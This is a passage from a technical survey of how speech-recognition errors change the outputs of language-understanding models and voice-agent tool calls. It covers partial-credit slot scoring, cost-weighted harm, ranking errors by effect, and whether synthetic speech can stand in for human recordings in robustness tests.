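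Some of the slot models' failures are presumably just differences in spelling, such as "10" for "ten", which a literal comparison counts as errors.

### Partial credit for slots

Bastianelli and colleagues give an example that contains both a misheard value and a value in the wrong slot. The user says "Make a calendar entry for brunch on Saturday morning with Aaronson", and the system returns the following:

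| Slot | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| `event_name` | brunch | brunch |
| `date` | Saturday | Saturday, and separately morning |
| `timeofday` | morning | nothing |
| `person` | Aaronson | Aron's son |

This scores zero under the all-or-nothing rule. Slot F1, the F-score over individual slots, is 4/(4 + 2 + 2), or 0.50, because there are two true positives (brunch and Saturday), two false positives (morning as a date, and "Aron's son") and two false negatives (the missing time of day, and "Aaronson").

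Slot F1 still treats "Aron's son" as no better than an empty slot. Bastianelli and colleagues designed another score, SLU-F1, to give some credit for a value that the recogniser garbled but the NLU model put in the right place. It works as follows:

1. Pair each returned slot with an expected slot of the same name, choosing the one with the closest value if there are several.
2. For each pair, add 1 to the true positives, and add the distance between the two values to both the false positives and the false negatives.
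3. Add 1 to the false positives for each returned slot without a partner, and 1 to the false negatives for each expected slot without one.

The procedure runs twice, with a different measure of distance between the two values each time. Word-F1 uses the word error rate, and Char-F1 uses the number of character edits divided by the length of the text. SLU-F1 adds the counts from both runs and computes one F-score from the totals.

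The word error rate for the person slot is 2, because the expected value has one word and the returned value has one substitution and one insertion. Turning "Aaronson" into "Aron's son" takes four character edits (deleting an "a" and inserting an apostrophe, an "s" and a space). Dividing four by the ten characters of the longer string gives a distance of 0.4.

| Measure | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Score |
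|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot F1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Word-F1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Char-F1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.68 |
| SLU-F1 | 6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.58 |

Word-F1 is no more lenient than slot F1 here, because splitting the name in two counts as two word errors. If the recogniser had split it into three, Word-F1 would have dropped to 0.43, below slot F1. Bastianelli and colleagues acknowledge that Word-F1 is harsh on small differences, such as "pizza" and "pizzas", and that Char-F1 can give credit to unrelated values that share letters.

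A simpler option is word-level slot accuracy, the share of expected slot words that the model returned in the right slot. In the brunch example, the model got two of four words right, or 0.50. This metric gives partial credit for a long value with one wrong word, but it ignores anything extra the model returned, such as the stray date.

Bastianelli and colleagues applied their scores to six pairings of a recogniser with an NLU model, using recordings of people in home and office conditions. SLU-F1 was 6.7 to 8.0 points higher than the strict F-score. Partial credit changed the systems' scores but not their ranking, which was the same under all four measures (the strict F-score, Word-F1, Char-F1 and SLU-F1).

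*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) uses two separate scores: an F-score for slot names, which ignores the values, and a character error rate for the values. For the brunch request, the F-score for slot names would be 0.75, since the model returned an extra date and no time of day. The misheard name would affect only the character error rate. Separate scores help a developer locate the source of an error, because the NLU model usually causes misplaced slots and the recogniser usually causes garbled values.

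### When a nearly correct value is useless

Partial credit can give a serious error a higher score than a minor one. The competition that Kubis and colleagues ran included the longer thermostat request, "adjust the temperature to 82 degrees fahrenheit on my reception room thermostat". If the recogniser transcribes "82" as "92", the model returns the right device and a value of "92 degrees fahrenheit". Only one of the value's three words and one of its 21 characters are wrong. Word-F1 is 0.86, Char-F1 is 0.98 and SLU-F1 is 0.91, but the thermostat is set ten degrees too high. The brunch entry scored only 0.58, though the user would probably recognise it in the calendar.

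*Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) therefore counts a name or technical term as correct only if every word in it is right. Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, apply the same rule to key phrases in transcripts. In one of their examples, a recogniser writes "Cloud Code" for "Claude Code", which gets the product's name wrong even though the sentence's word error rate is only 1.69%.

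Other papers favor giving more partial credit. *SpokenUS* (2026), which simulates users of spoken dialogue systems, prefers slot F1 to a yes-or-no test of task success because slot F1 captures partial completion of the user's goal. *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024), a measure for systems that track slots over a conversation, lists the lack of partial credit within a slot value as one of its limitations.

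The usefulness of a nearly correct value depends on the downstream module that receives it. Roy (2021) points out in *Semantic-WER* that many companies can check a spelled-out name against their customer records. If the recogniser drops a letter from "h a r v e y", the lookup may still find Harvey, so the error should count for little. A contact list might correct "Aron's son" in the same way, but no lookup will turn 92 back into 82. It therefore makes sense to require an exact match for numbers, dates and identifiers, after converting "ten" and "10" to the same form, and to give partial credit only for free text and for names that the product looks up. If the lookup is available, running it on both the correct and the recognised value and comparing the results is better than any measure of spelling.

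Partial credit also fits the comparison before and after a recognition error. Let q(z) be the partial-credit score of an outcome z against e(s), from 0 to 1. Then, over all the altered transcripts,

total fall = sum of max(0, q(b(s)) − q(a(s)))

total rise = sum of max(0, q(a(s)) − q(b(s)))

If a model gets one of an utterance's three slots correct before the recognition error and two correct after it, the utterance now adds one third to the rise, whereas the strict rule would record I→I. Keeping the two sums separate prevents gains from cancelling losses, as they do in an accuracy difference. A tester would still have to count changed outcomes separately, because two different wrong outcomes can have the same q.

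### Weighting changes by their cost

A more direct way to measure seriousness is to put a cost on each outcome. Let c(z, e) be the cost of carrying out z when the user wanted e, with a cost of zero when they match. The harm that a recognition error does to an utterance is then

harm(s) = c(a(s), e(s)) − c(b(s), e(s))

If every wrong outcome has a harm of 1, the average harm equals the drop in accuracy, and I→I changes contribute nothing. If some wrong outcomes are more harmful than others, these changes do contribute, as when the poor thermostat model goes from `get_temp()` to the more harmful `set_temp(32)`.

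The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the costs. Wei and Zhao argue that even if a name matters more than a filler word, it is unclear whether it should cost 2, 5 or 10 across subtitles, meetings, finance and in-car controls. The choice can decide which system wins. Suppose recognition errors cause one assistant to play the wrong song ten times and unlock the wrong door once, while another plays two wrong songs and unlocks two wrong doors. If a door costs as much as w songs, the totals are 10 + w and 2 + 2w:

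| Cost of a door, in songs | Ten songs, one door | Two songs, two doors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 |

The assistant with two wrong doors comes out ahead until a door costs more than eight songs.

In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) tested 13 configurations of a real billing voice agent on 306 simulated phone calls each. They gave each type of failure a fixed severity from S1 (cosmetic) to S5 (critical). For instance, a reply more than three seconds late is S3, and wrong account information is S4. A call passes if the agent achieves the caller's goal with no failure at S3 or above.

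Baali and Raj then changed the threshold, and their results don't support their description of the agents' ranking as stable. The configuration with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 19% of calls at the S3 threshold, which put it joint tenth. At the S4 threshold, where a late reply no longer makes a call fail, it passed 65% and came second. Timing alone had caused 140 of its calls to fail. A company whose callers will tolerate a pause should choose a different agent from one whose callers will hang up, so no fixed severity scale can be used to pick the right agent for both.

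Wei and Zhao avoid graded weights by marking certain phrases as key and counting only errors in those. Key phrases are easier to agree on than graded weights, but this still amounts to using weights of one and zero, so an error in a product name counts as much as one in a version number, regardless of how the application uses them.

*SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, proposes one scale for all uses. An error scores 0 if it affects only the wording, 1 if it changes how a listener would take the utterance but leaves the intended outcome intact, and 2 if it changes the outcome, with intermediate steps for borderline cases. The worst error in a transcript sets the base score, and the number of errors can add less than a third of a point. Harmless errors therefore can't outweigh a serious one, however many there are, and there is no need to decide how many of them equal one wrong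 departure time. But the scale doesn't distinguish between more and less harmful outcomes, so the wrong song and the open door would both score 2. Averaging over a test set also allows minor errors to add up to a serious one, since two errors that score 1 then count the same as one that scores 2.

Most attempts to grade recognition errors work on the words of the transcript, before a command has been derived from them. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a study of errors in text read from images, lists six speech error rates that replace WER's equal weighting of words with weights from sources such as named entities, learned word importance and clinicians' ratings. The answer error rate of Pulikodan and colleagues weights words indirectly, because an error in a word counts more when more of the questions depend on that word.

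Roy's formula shows how such weights can understate serious errors in commands. It gives the full penalty to a wrong name or sentiment word. Any other substitution carries no penalty if the two words have similar embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and deleting any other word carries a penalty of one divided by the sentence length. Dropping "don't" from "don't set the temperature to 22" would therefore add a penalty of only one sixth, although it reverses the request. Changing "22" to "32" could add no penalty, since embeddings often place numbers close together. Roy allows users to set their own weights for particular words, which would fix both cases only if users had anticipated them.

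Roy also compared several settings of an extra importance weight with the ratings that ten people gave to errors in 60 sentences. A weight of 1 best fit the ratings for sentences with one named entity, and a weight of 2 best fit the rest. Since the best weight varied within one small test, it is unlikely to carry over from a music player to a bank. A tester can instead publish how many changes of each kind occurred and the range of severity weights over which one system beats another. For example, one system might be better as long as a door error counts for no more than eight song errors. Readers can then apply their own weights.

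### Ranking recognition errors by their effect

How much a wrong action costs depends on the product, but any developer with test data can look for the recognition errors that tend to produce one. Kubis and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Align the reference text with the recognised text, using the Ratcliff–Obershelp algorithm. It finds the longest stretch that the two texts share, then repeats the search on either side of it.
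2. Turn each remaining difference into an edit operation that would restore the correct word. If the recogniser wrote "mail" for "email", the operation is to add the prefix "e" to "mail".
3. Label each utterance 1 if the change in its outcome is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The developer decides which changes count. To match R123, all three kinds do.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the edit operations.

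The regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

where p is the probability of a harmful change and xⱼ is 1 if the transcript needs operation j and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βⱼ measures how much higher the odds of harm are when that error is present and the other listed errors are the same. A coefficient of 1.1, for example, means that the odds are about three times as high. Sorting the operations by coefficient gives a ranking of recognition errors by apparent harm.

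This ranking differed from a ranking by frequency. Of the 20 errors with the most harmful coefficients, 14 were not among the 20 most frequent errors with FastSpeech, and 16 were not with Tacotron. "Ollie" for "olly" was the most frequent error with FastSpeech and the third most frequent with Tacotron, but it was on neither list of harmful errors. "Max" for "macs", which sounds the same, was on the harmful list for FastSpeech. A team that fixed the most common errors first would have spent much of its time on errors that rarely changed an outcome.

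The rankings are unreliable, though. The two lists of frequent errors share 11 entries, while the two lists of harmful errors share only four. The requests, the recogniser and the NLU models were the same, so only the synthetic voice can account for the difference. Many of the supposedly harmful errors are odd ones, such as "reburnet" for "burnette", that are unlikely to have occurred often. If an error occurs only twice and the outcome happens to change both times, the regression can assign it a large coefficient.

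Even a stable coefficient would not prove that the error caused the change, because the regression includes only the words the recogniser got wrong, not the rest of the sentence. For example, "Pondicherry" with one "r" missing or added is on both harmful lists. Perhaps the misspelling itself causes the change, or perhaps people mention Pondicherry in requests that are already difficult for the model, where any error would change its answer. The effect of an operation can also depend on the sentence, since a spurious "a" may be harmless before "timer" but harmful before a name.

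"pm" where the reference text has "p. m." ranks first on both lists. Its high coefficient may arise because models trained on the longer form handle the shorter one worse, or because the outcome contains the same time in a different spelling and the strict comparison counts that as a change.

### Changing one word at a time

A researcher can test whether an altered word causes a wrong action by changing only that word. Wang and colleagues based their study on this idea. Each request is compared with altered versions of itself, so a request that is difficult for other reasons is equally difficult in every condition.

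They drew 600 English requests at random from two benchmarks of spoken tool calling, VoiceAgentBench and BFCL Audio, and excluded six that failed eligibility checks. Of the remaining 594, 540 called for a tool and 54 did not. They sorted the words of each request into seven roles by their function in the expected tool call. Two people independently labelled a sample of 120 requests without seeing the agent's results, and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

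For 210 of the requests, every role allowed one unambiguous edit. The edits within a request had the same size and type, so if one replaced a single word, they all did. The table gives the results for the main agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the net loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a check. Harmed requests are C→I, rescued requests are I→C, and the net loss is the number harmed minus the number rescued, as a percentage of the 210.

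| Role of the edited words | Harmed | Rescued | Net loss, Qwen | Net loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation that changes whether or how to act | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Number, time, date or identifier used in the call | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Named person, place, product or similar used in the call | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Intent cue, which selects the tool | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Any other slot value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
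| Function word outside all of these | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Anything else | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The five roles that matter to the call lost 17.3 points on average, against 2.1 for the two that don't. The order within the five is less certain. The 95% intervals for negation (20.0 to 31.9 points) and numbers (16.7 to 27.6 points) overlap, so their order could easily be reversed. However, both agents produced the same order, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

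When Wang and colleagues stopped requiring edits to the same request to be equally large, the average loss for the five roles rose to 20.6 points, which overstates the effect by about a fifth.

The edits harmed 216 outcomes, counting each role separately. In nearly half (103), the agent called the right tool with a wrong argument value, which was also the most common failure in the direct-audio models that Laskar and colleagues tested. Another 48 had missing or invalid arguments. In 42 the agent chose the wrong tool, in 17 it wrongly decided whether to call a tool at all, and in 6 it produced output that the software couldn't read. These last three groups make up 30% of the harmed outcomes, and partial credit for slot values would not help grade them.

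### Predicting which errors will do harm

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a word's role says more about the danger than simpler descriptions of the error do. They took the requests that the agent handled correctly from the reference text and trained logistic regressions to predict which edits would make it fail. Each regression had all the information of the one before it and something extra:

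| Information added | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size and type of edit, length of request, benchmark | 0.62 |
| Distance in meaning between the two texts, from the language model BERT | 0.68 |
| Roy's Semantic-WER | 0.70 |
| Whether the edit touched any critical words | 0.73 |
| Which role those words had | 0.78 |

AUC is the probability that the regression assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen harmful edit than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. Using the role instead of just "critical or not" raised the AUC by 0.05 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). The gain is modest, but it means that marking phrases as key and treating them all alike, as Wei and Zhao propose, discards some information about which errors will matter, at least for tool calls.

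The regression trained on Qwen's failures also predicted Llama's, with an AUC of 0.74 with roles and 0.69 without. Wang and colleagues give no interval for that difference, so it may be partly chance. The method can help a developer choose test cases, but it can't alert a live agent to recognition errors because it needs the reference text and the expected call.

The losses by role could serve as weights based on measurement instead of opinion, but they would reflect only how likely an error is to produce a wrong action. Developers would still need to estimate how serious each wrong action is in their product.

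### From chosen edits to real ones

A recogniser doesn't make one tidy error per request, so Wang and colleagues also ran the 594 requests through three recognisers. Word error rates were between 6.3% and 8.1%, and the agent's accuracy fell from 82.3% on the reference texts to between 71.9% and 74.9%. Pooling the three recognisers, they counted how often a wrong action followed an error in each role:

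| Role of the misheard words | Transcripts with such an error | Followed by a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 42 | 20 (48%) |
| Number | 104 | 35 (34%) |
| Named entity | 128 | 37 (29%) |
| Intent cue | 87 | 23 (26%) |
| Other slot value | 159 | 29 (18%) |
| Function word | 201 | 19 (9%) |
| Anything else | 236 | 17 (7%) |

The order is the same as for the matched edits, which is encouraging. But a transcript with errors in several roles appears in several rows, so a change caused by a misrecognised number may also be counted under a function word error in the same sentence. Like the coefficients of Kubis and colleagues, these figures show what occurs together without isolating a cause.

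They do show how often each kind of error occurs, which the matched edits leave out. Errors in negation were the most dangerous but also the rarest. Errors in names were three times as common, so they preceded nearly twice as many wrong actions (37 against 20). A developer who wants to reduce the total number of wrong actions might start with names, while one worried about an assistant doing the opposite of what the user said would start with negation.

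Both agents are small by current standards, and a larger model might recover more of the altered requests or take the altered text more literally. The requests are all in English and the speech is synthetic. The 210 edited requests are more detailed than usual because each needed something to edit in every role, which excludes requests like "set the temperature to 22" that don't contain a name. The matching equalises how many words change, but not how much the meaning changes or how likely a recogniser is to make that mistake. Replacing "the" with "a" changes the meaning less than replacing "22" with "32", which is part of why it does less harm.

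A technique that Lu and colleagues use for their transcript scores could combine the two approaches. When a transcript has several errors, they build one version for each, keeping that error and correcting the rest. Running an NLU model on every version would show which of the recogniser's own errors is enough on its own to change the outcome. This would take one extra run per error and would miss errors that do harm only in combination. The regression could help choose which errors to check first.

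## Where the recognition errors for a test come from

Kubis and colleagues transcribed the same human recordings of spoken requests with two recognisers and ran one intent model on both sets of transcripts. The model's R123 was 0.82 with Whisper and 0.59 with wav2vec 2.0, although only the recognition errors differed.

Testers can get recognition errors in four ways. They can record people speaking, have a synthetic voice read the text (back transcription), write software that imitates a recogniser's mistakes, or edit the text by hand.

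| Source of errors | Realism | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speakers | Real voices and a real recogniser | High, since people must read every request | Speaker and noise, but not which word goes wrong |
| Back transcription | A real recogniser but a synthetic voice | Low, mostly computing time | Voice and noise, but not which word goes wrong |
| Software that imitates errors | Depends on the rules or the training data | Very low once the software exists | Type and rate of error |
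| Single edits by hand | Plausible errors, but not at their natural frequency | Moderate, since someone must write and check each edit | Complete |

### Recorded speakers

Feng, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *ASR-GLUE*, hired three men and three women from the United States to read test sentences for six language tasks, such as classifying film reviews. Each person read every sentence in quiet surroundings. The researchers then made two noisier copies of each recording by adding room echo and background sounds such as ringing phones and passing vehicles. They set the noise level by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

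SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

The medium-noise copies had a ratio of 15 dB, so the speech had about 32 times the power of the noise. The high-noise copies had a ratio of 10 dB, or ten times the power.

The speaker mattered at least as much as the noise. On the film reviews, the first speaker's WER rose from 11.5% in quiet to 26.0% in high noise, while the sixth speaker's rose from 38.4% to 55.3%. The language model BERT classified the first speaker's reviews more accurately than the sixth speaker's by 27% to 32%. The recogniser was weak by current standards, so these gaps may be smaller today, but the results of a test with only one speaker could still depend mostly on that person's speech.

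Recordings can also leave out errors in numbers and names, which are among the most harmful in spoken commands. To limit the cost, Feng and colleagues recorded only a sample of the sentences, and they excluded those with abbreviations, amounts of money, or unusual names and addresses. The speakers could also make small changes, such as "can't" for "cannot", so a transcript could differ from the reference text even if the recogniser got every word right.

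Recording is still expensive. *Talk2Agent* uses 2,355 recordings, about 32 hours of speech, to cover 411 computer tasks. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a benchmark of more than 100 languages and dialects, combines human recordings with synthetic speech, partly because recordings of rare dialects are slow and costly to collect.

### Imitated errors and hand edits

Text edits avoid that cost. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, present LAUG, a toolkit that alters the user's side of written dialogues in four ways:

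- Word edits follow rules. The software replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, deletes and swaps words, but leaves slot values alone. A separate rule replaces a whole slot value and updates the annotation to match, for example from "Cambridge" to "Liverpool".
- A language model paraphrases the utterance.
- Speech disfluencies are partly learned. A model trained on transcribed telephone conversations predicts where a speaker would pause or repeat a word, and the software adds an "um" or a repetition there. Fixed rules add false starts and self-corrections.
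- Back transcription uses the synthesiser gTTS and the recogniser DeepSpeech2.

LAUG includes both rule-based edits and a real recogniser, and its results show that training without the recogniser's output does little to prepare models for recognition errors. On the dialogue dataset MultiWOZ, BERT's F-score fell from 93.4 on the original text to 82.4 on the back-transcribed text. Training on all four kinds of alteration raised the back-transcribed score to 89.9. Training on only edited words, paraphrases and hesitations raised it to 83.5, and a second model, MILU, gained nothing from this training. Some of the difference may come from number formats, since DeepSpeech2 wrote "13:45" as "thirteen forty five", which a model is unlikely to learn from edited text.

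LAUG also changes the expected outcome to fit the recogniser's text. If the recogniser writes "lester" for "Leicester", the software looks for a similar word in the transcript and makes "lester" the correct place of departure. If the value has changed too much to find, the software discards it along with its label. LAUG therefore tests how well a model interprets the transcript and omits some of the worst recognition errors. Its figures aren't comparable with scores from tests that keep e(s) fixed.

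Hand edits, like the matched edits of Wang and colleagues, give the tester the most control but don't show how often each error occurs. Text-only tests have the advantage of isolating the language model. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, give the model the caller's words as text, in the form they take after speech recognition, and neither simulate nor score any audio.

### Testing synthetic speech against recordings

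Back transcription is a compromise between these methods, because the recogniser is real and only the voice is artificial. Kubis and colleagues checked the voices in two ways.

Kubis and colleagues first took a random 10% of the clips whose transcripts differed from the original text. An annotator compared each clip with both texts, without knowing which was the original. The original was at least as close to the audio as the transcript in 84% of the Tacotron clips and 86% of the FastSpeech clips, and Kubis and colleagues considered this quality acceptable.

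In the remaining clips, about one in seven, the recogniser's text was closer to the audio. The synthesiser had presumably mispronounced something and the recogniser had transcribed the mispronunciation, so these were not really recognition errors. When Kubis and colleagues repeated the check with wav2vec 2.0, the share of acceptable clips rose to between 91% and 92%, although the voices were the same. Each sample contained about as many bad clips as before (18 or 19, against 16 or 19 with Whisper), but the samples were nearly twice as large because wav2vec 2.0 made many more errors of its own. Faults in the synthetic voice therefore distort a test more when the recogniser is good.

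The recogniser itself also causes some of the errors on names. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* that a recogniser missed 33% to 67% of very rare words even when people read them aloud. On one dataset, synthetic voices seemed to get 10% to 13% of such words wrong. When the researchers checked every word with two more families of recognisers, the apparent error rate fell to between 3% and 5%, counting only words that at least one recogniser could make out.

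In their second check, Kubis and colleagues compared synthetic speech with SLURP's home and office recordings of over a hundred people. With Whisper, the six robustness scores for synthetic and human speech differed by 0.03 on average and by no more than 0.08. They concluded that synthetic speech can replace recordings.

Their appendix repeats the comparison with wav2vec 2.0, and the results there do not support that conclusion. The table gives R123 for both recognisers:

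| Recogniser | Model | Human recordings | FastSpeech | Tacotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Domain | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Whisper | Intent | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Whisper | Slots | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Domain | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Intent | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Slots | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Across all six scores, the average difference with wav2vec 2.0 is 0.09, three times the figure for Whisper, and the largest is 0.15. With human speech, the domain changed for 35% of the altered transcripts, but a tester who had only synthetic speech would have expected 20% to 22%.

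The most likely reason is the training data. Both synthesisers were trained on LJ Speech, which is part of LibriVox, a collection of audiobook recordings. The version of wav2vec 2.0 in the experiment was also trained on LibriVox, and then on LibriSpeech, another audiobook dataset. The synthesised speech therefore resembled its training data much more than recordings of people talking across a room did. Whisper's developers trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from diverse sources, so the change of voice and room should affect it less. This explanation is an inference, which could be tested by repeating the experiment with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on more varied speech.

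The nearly equal slot scores for synthetic and human speech with wav2vec 2.0 don't show that the synthetic errors are realistic. One misrecognized name is enough to change a slot, and wav2vec 2.0's mistakes changed about 70% of the slot outcomes on both kinds of speech. Changing the domain probably requires more errors in the sentence, and sentences with that many errors may have been more common in the human recordings.

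Whisper's WER was 16% on the recordings and 11% to 12% on the synthetic speech. The robustness scores for the two kinds of speech can match even if human speech produces more altered transcripts, because the scores use only those transcripts. A tester could therefore estimate R123 well from synthetic speech and still underestimate how many users get the wrong action.

### Other comparisons

Two studies found larger gaps between real speech and simulated input, but both changed more than the voice. Liu and colleagues collected 240 spoken utterances from real users. BERT's F-score was 65.2 on these, compared with an average of 87.0 on the four kinds of altered text. However, the users chose their own words, and the researchers found that unfamiliar wording contributed to 21 of BERT's 48 errors.

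*VoxMind* (2026) tests an agent that takes audio directly. On 150 requests, the agent chose the right tool 93.3% of the time with synthetic speech and 86.0% with human speech, a difference of 11 requests. The share with correct arguments fell from 67.3% to 60.7%. But 60 of the human recordings contained deliberate stuttering, hesitation or background noise, and the synthetic versions had none of these. The published scores don't separate the 90 ordinary recordings from the other 60, so most of the gap could come from those 60.

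In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) controlled these differences better. They took 507 recordings of Turkish sentences and made synthetic copies that were progressively closer to the originals, first with a stock voice, then with a clone of the speaker's voice, then with the background noise and sound quality of the original recording. They measured only WER, not commands.

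To judge a synthetic test set S, they calculated how many human recordings it was worth. This is the number n for which

E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|

Here W is a recogniser's WER on all the human recordings, Ŵ(n) is its WER on n of them chosen at random, and W(S) is its WER on the synthetic set. The synthetic set is equivalent to n recordings if W(S) differs from W by as much as Ŵ(n) does on average.

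The 507 clips made with a stock voice from the synthesiser XTTS-v2 were together worth only 9 recordings. The best set used voices cloned with another synthesiser, Chatterbox, and reproduced the noise and sound quality of the original recordings. This set was worth 122 recordings in a test with six recognisers (95% interval 49 to 239) and 70 in a test with 19.

Synthetic speech was sometimes easier to recognise than human speech and sometimes harder. The stock XTTS-v2 voice gave a WER 5.7 points lower than the recordings, while a stock Chatterbox voice gave a WER 4.5 points higher than a second set of Turkish recordings. The gap can be much larger for speakers whom synthesisers imitate badly. Tuncer and colleagues cite another study, WildASR, that found almost six times as many errors on real children's speech as on synthetic children's speech.

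Robustness criteria apply to individual utterances, so it also matters whether recognisers make errors on the same sentences in synthetic and human speech. The correlation between a sentence's WER in the two versions was 0.38 for the stock XTTS-v2 voice and 0.55 for the Chatterbox clones. For the stock voice, 24% of the results were false alarms, where a recogniser made an error on the synthetic clip but none on the recording. A third synthesiser, VoxCPM2, reached a correlation of 0.62 with cloned voices, but its clips were only as useful as 3 recordings because they were far too easy to recognise.

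Even two synthetic readings in the same cloned voice correlated at only 0.69. This may help explain why the lists of harmful errors that Kubis and colleagues made with two synthesisers overlapped so little. A tester who wants to know which particular requests or words are fragile should use several readings of each request, preferably in several voices.

Synthetic speech did better on coarser questions. The six recognisers ranked in the same order on synthetic speech from Chatterbox as on the main set of human recordings. A developer could reasonably use synthetic speech to rule out a much weaker recogniser, but not to choose between two that perform similarly.

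### Converting text benchmarks to speech

Researchers now often turn existing text benchmarks into speech, but some of the material has to be removed first. *Voxtral* (2025), a report on speech models, describes filtering out prompts that nobody could say naturally, such as tables, and rewriting symbols and code when a fixed rule can make them speakable.

Laskar and colleagues converted two tool-calling benchmarks to speech, keeping their tools and correct answers. They generated audio of each request with three speech synthesisers, using one male and one female voice from each. They then mixed in noise recorded in places such as cars, cafés and kitchens, at signal-to-noise ratios of 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB.

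Two co-authors listened to 300 clips, half of them noisy, and judged 97.7% of the clean clips and 94.3% of the noisy ones faithful to the text. The benchmark includes every clip, so a few of its failures probably come from audio that doesn't contain the intended request. A check by independent listeners would have been stronger, but the low WER on the clean clips (3.4% to 4.9% with Whisper) also suggests that most of them were intelligible.

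The effect of noise is harder to interpret. With one synthesiser, WER rose from 4.75% on clean clips to 7.33% at 20 dB, where speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, but was 7.15% at 5 dB, where speech has only about three times the power. If noise were causing the extra errors, there should be more of them at 5 dB. The clean and noisy clips may differ in some other way, and until someone identifies it, the results are weak evidence of how a voice agent copes with increasing noise.

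Laskar and colleagues call their synthetic speech an "optimistic deployment proxy". They argue that if agents already fail on controlled audio, spontaneous speech will probably be harder. This is sensible, since real calls include interruptions and unfinished sentences. But Tuncer and colleagues show that a particular synthetic voice can be harder to recognise than human speech, so a failure in the test doesn't guarantee a failure in use.

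### What a published score should include

The choice of voice can change a result considerably. In the tests by Laskar and colleagues, one model's score on the same requests ranged from 54.0 to 64.0 depending on which of six synthetic voices read them. Acoustic conditions also affect some systems more than others. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents, Google's agent scored 5 points lower in realistic conditions with noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking than with clean audio, while the agents from xAI and OpenAI scored 12 to 14 points lower.

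A figure such as "R123 = 0.80" is therefore incomplete without the conditions that produced it. To repeat the test, another researcher needs:

- the recogniser's exact version and settings, and any clean-up of its text, such as converting "ten" to "10"
- the speakers, or the synthesiser and its voices, including whether they are clones and how many readings there were
- the source and level of any noise and echo
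- the dataset, the utterances left out, and whether the expected outcomes stayed fixed
- the WER and the number of altered transcripts

Anyone using synthetic speech should also record people reading a small sample of the requests and publish both sets of scores. Tuncer and colleagues recommend this for tests of recognisers, and the wav2vec 2.0 results are a good reason to do it for NLU models too. The recordings have to go through the same recogniser as the synthetic speech, because a synthetic voice that gives reliable scores with one recogniser may give misleading scores with another.

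Publishing the reference and recognised text of every utterance would help most, because other researchers could then test a new NLU model on the same errors, even after the original recogniser is no longer available. Models that take audio directly can't use those transcripts, so a test meant for them as well needs to include the audio.

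## Comparing models of different design

Kubis and colleagues describe their method as independent of an NLU model's architecture. It is independent in the sense that the five recorded values include a model's outcomes but nothing about how it reached them, so a tester could record them for a set of hand-written rules as easily as for a large language model. But being able to score two models doesn't make their scores comparable, and Kubis and colleagues scored only versions of XLM-RoBERTa. No later study seems to have applied the six scores to models of different architectures, so the evidence on how such comparisons go wrong comes from tests that used other measures.

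### Giving every model the same requests

R1 includes only the requests that a model got right from the reference text, so two models' R1 scores can be based on different requests. Suppose a recogniser alters 100 transcripts, and a tester gives them to a strong model and a weak one. The strong model gets 90 of the reference texts right, including all 50 that the weak model gets right.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
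|---|---|---|
| Right on the reference text | 90 | 50 |
| Of those, wrong on the recognised text | 18 | 5 |
| R1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Lost among the 50 that both had right | 4 | 5 |
| R1 on those 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The weak model has the better R1 only because its score leaves out 40 requests that it got wrong even without recognition errors. Those requests are presumably harder, and recognition errors made the strong model fail on 14 of them. On the 50 requests that both models got right without recognition errors, the strong model did slightly better when errors were present. It was also right both with and without errors on 72 requests, compared with 45 for the weak model.

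Of the six scores, only R123 and R123+ have the same denominator for every model that receives the same transcripts. Even these scores don't make models of different design fully comparable, because they also give a model credit for repeating its mistakes, and a weaker model has more mistakes to repeat.

Drops in accuracy are misleading for a similar reason. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoken Function Calling*, tested language models on tool calls for everyday requests, first from the correct text and then from transcripts by Whisper. The last two columns follow from their results:

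| Model | Correct text | Through Whisper | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64.02% | 48.96% | 15.1 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.83% | 47.27% | 15.6 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.86% | 15.90% | 5.0 | 76% |

Llama lost a third as many points as Qwen3-32B, but it had only a third as much accuracy to lose. All three models kept about three quarters of what they had. (This ratio isn't R1, because requests that went from wrong to right offset some of the losses.)

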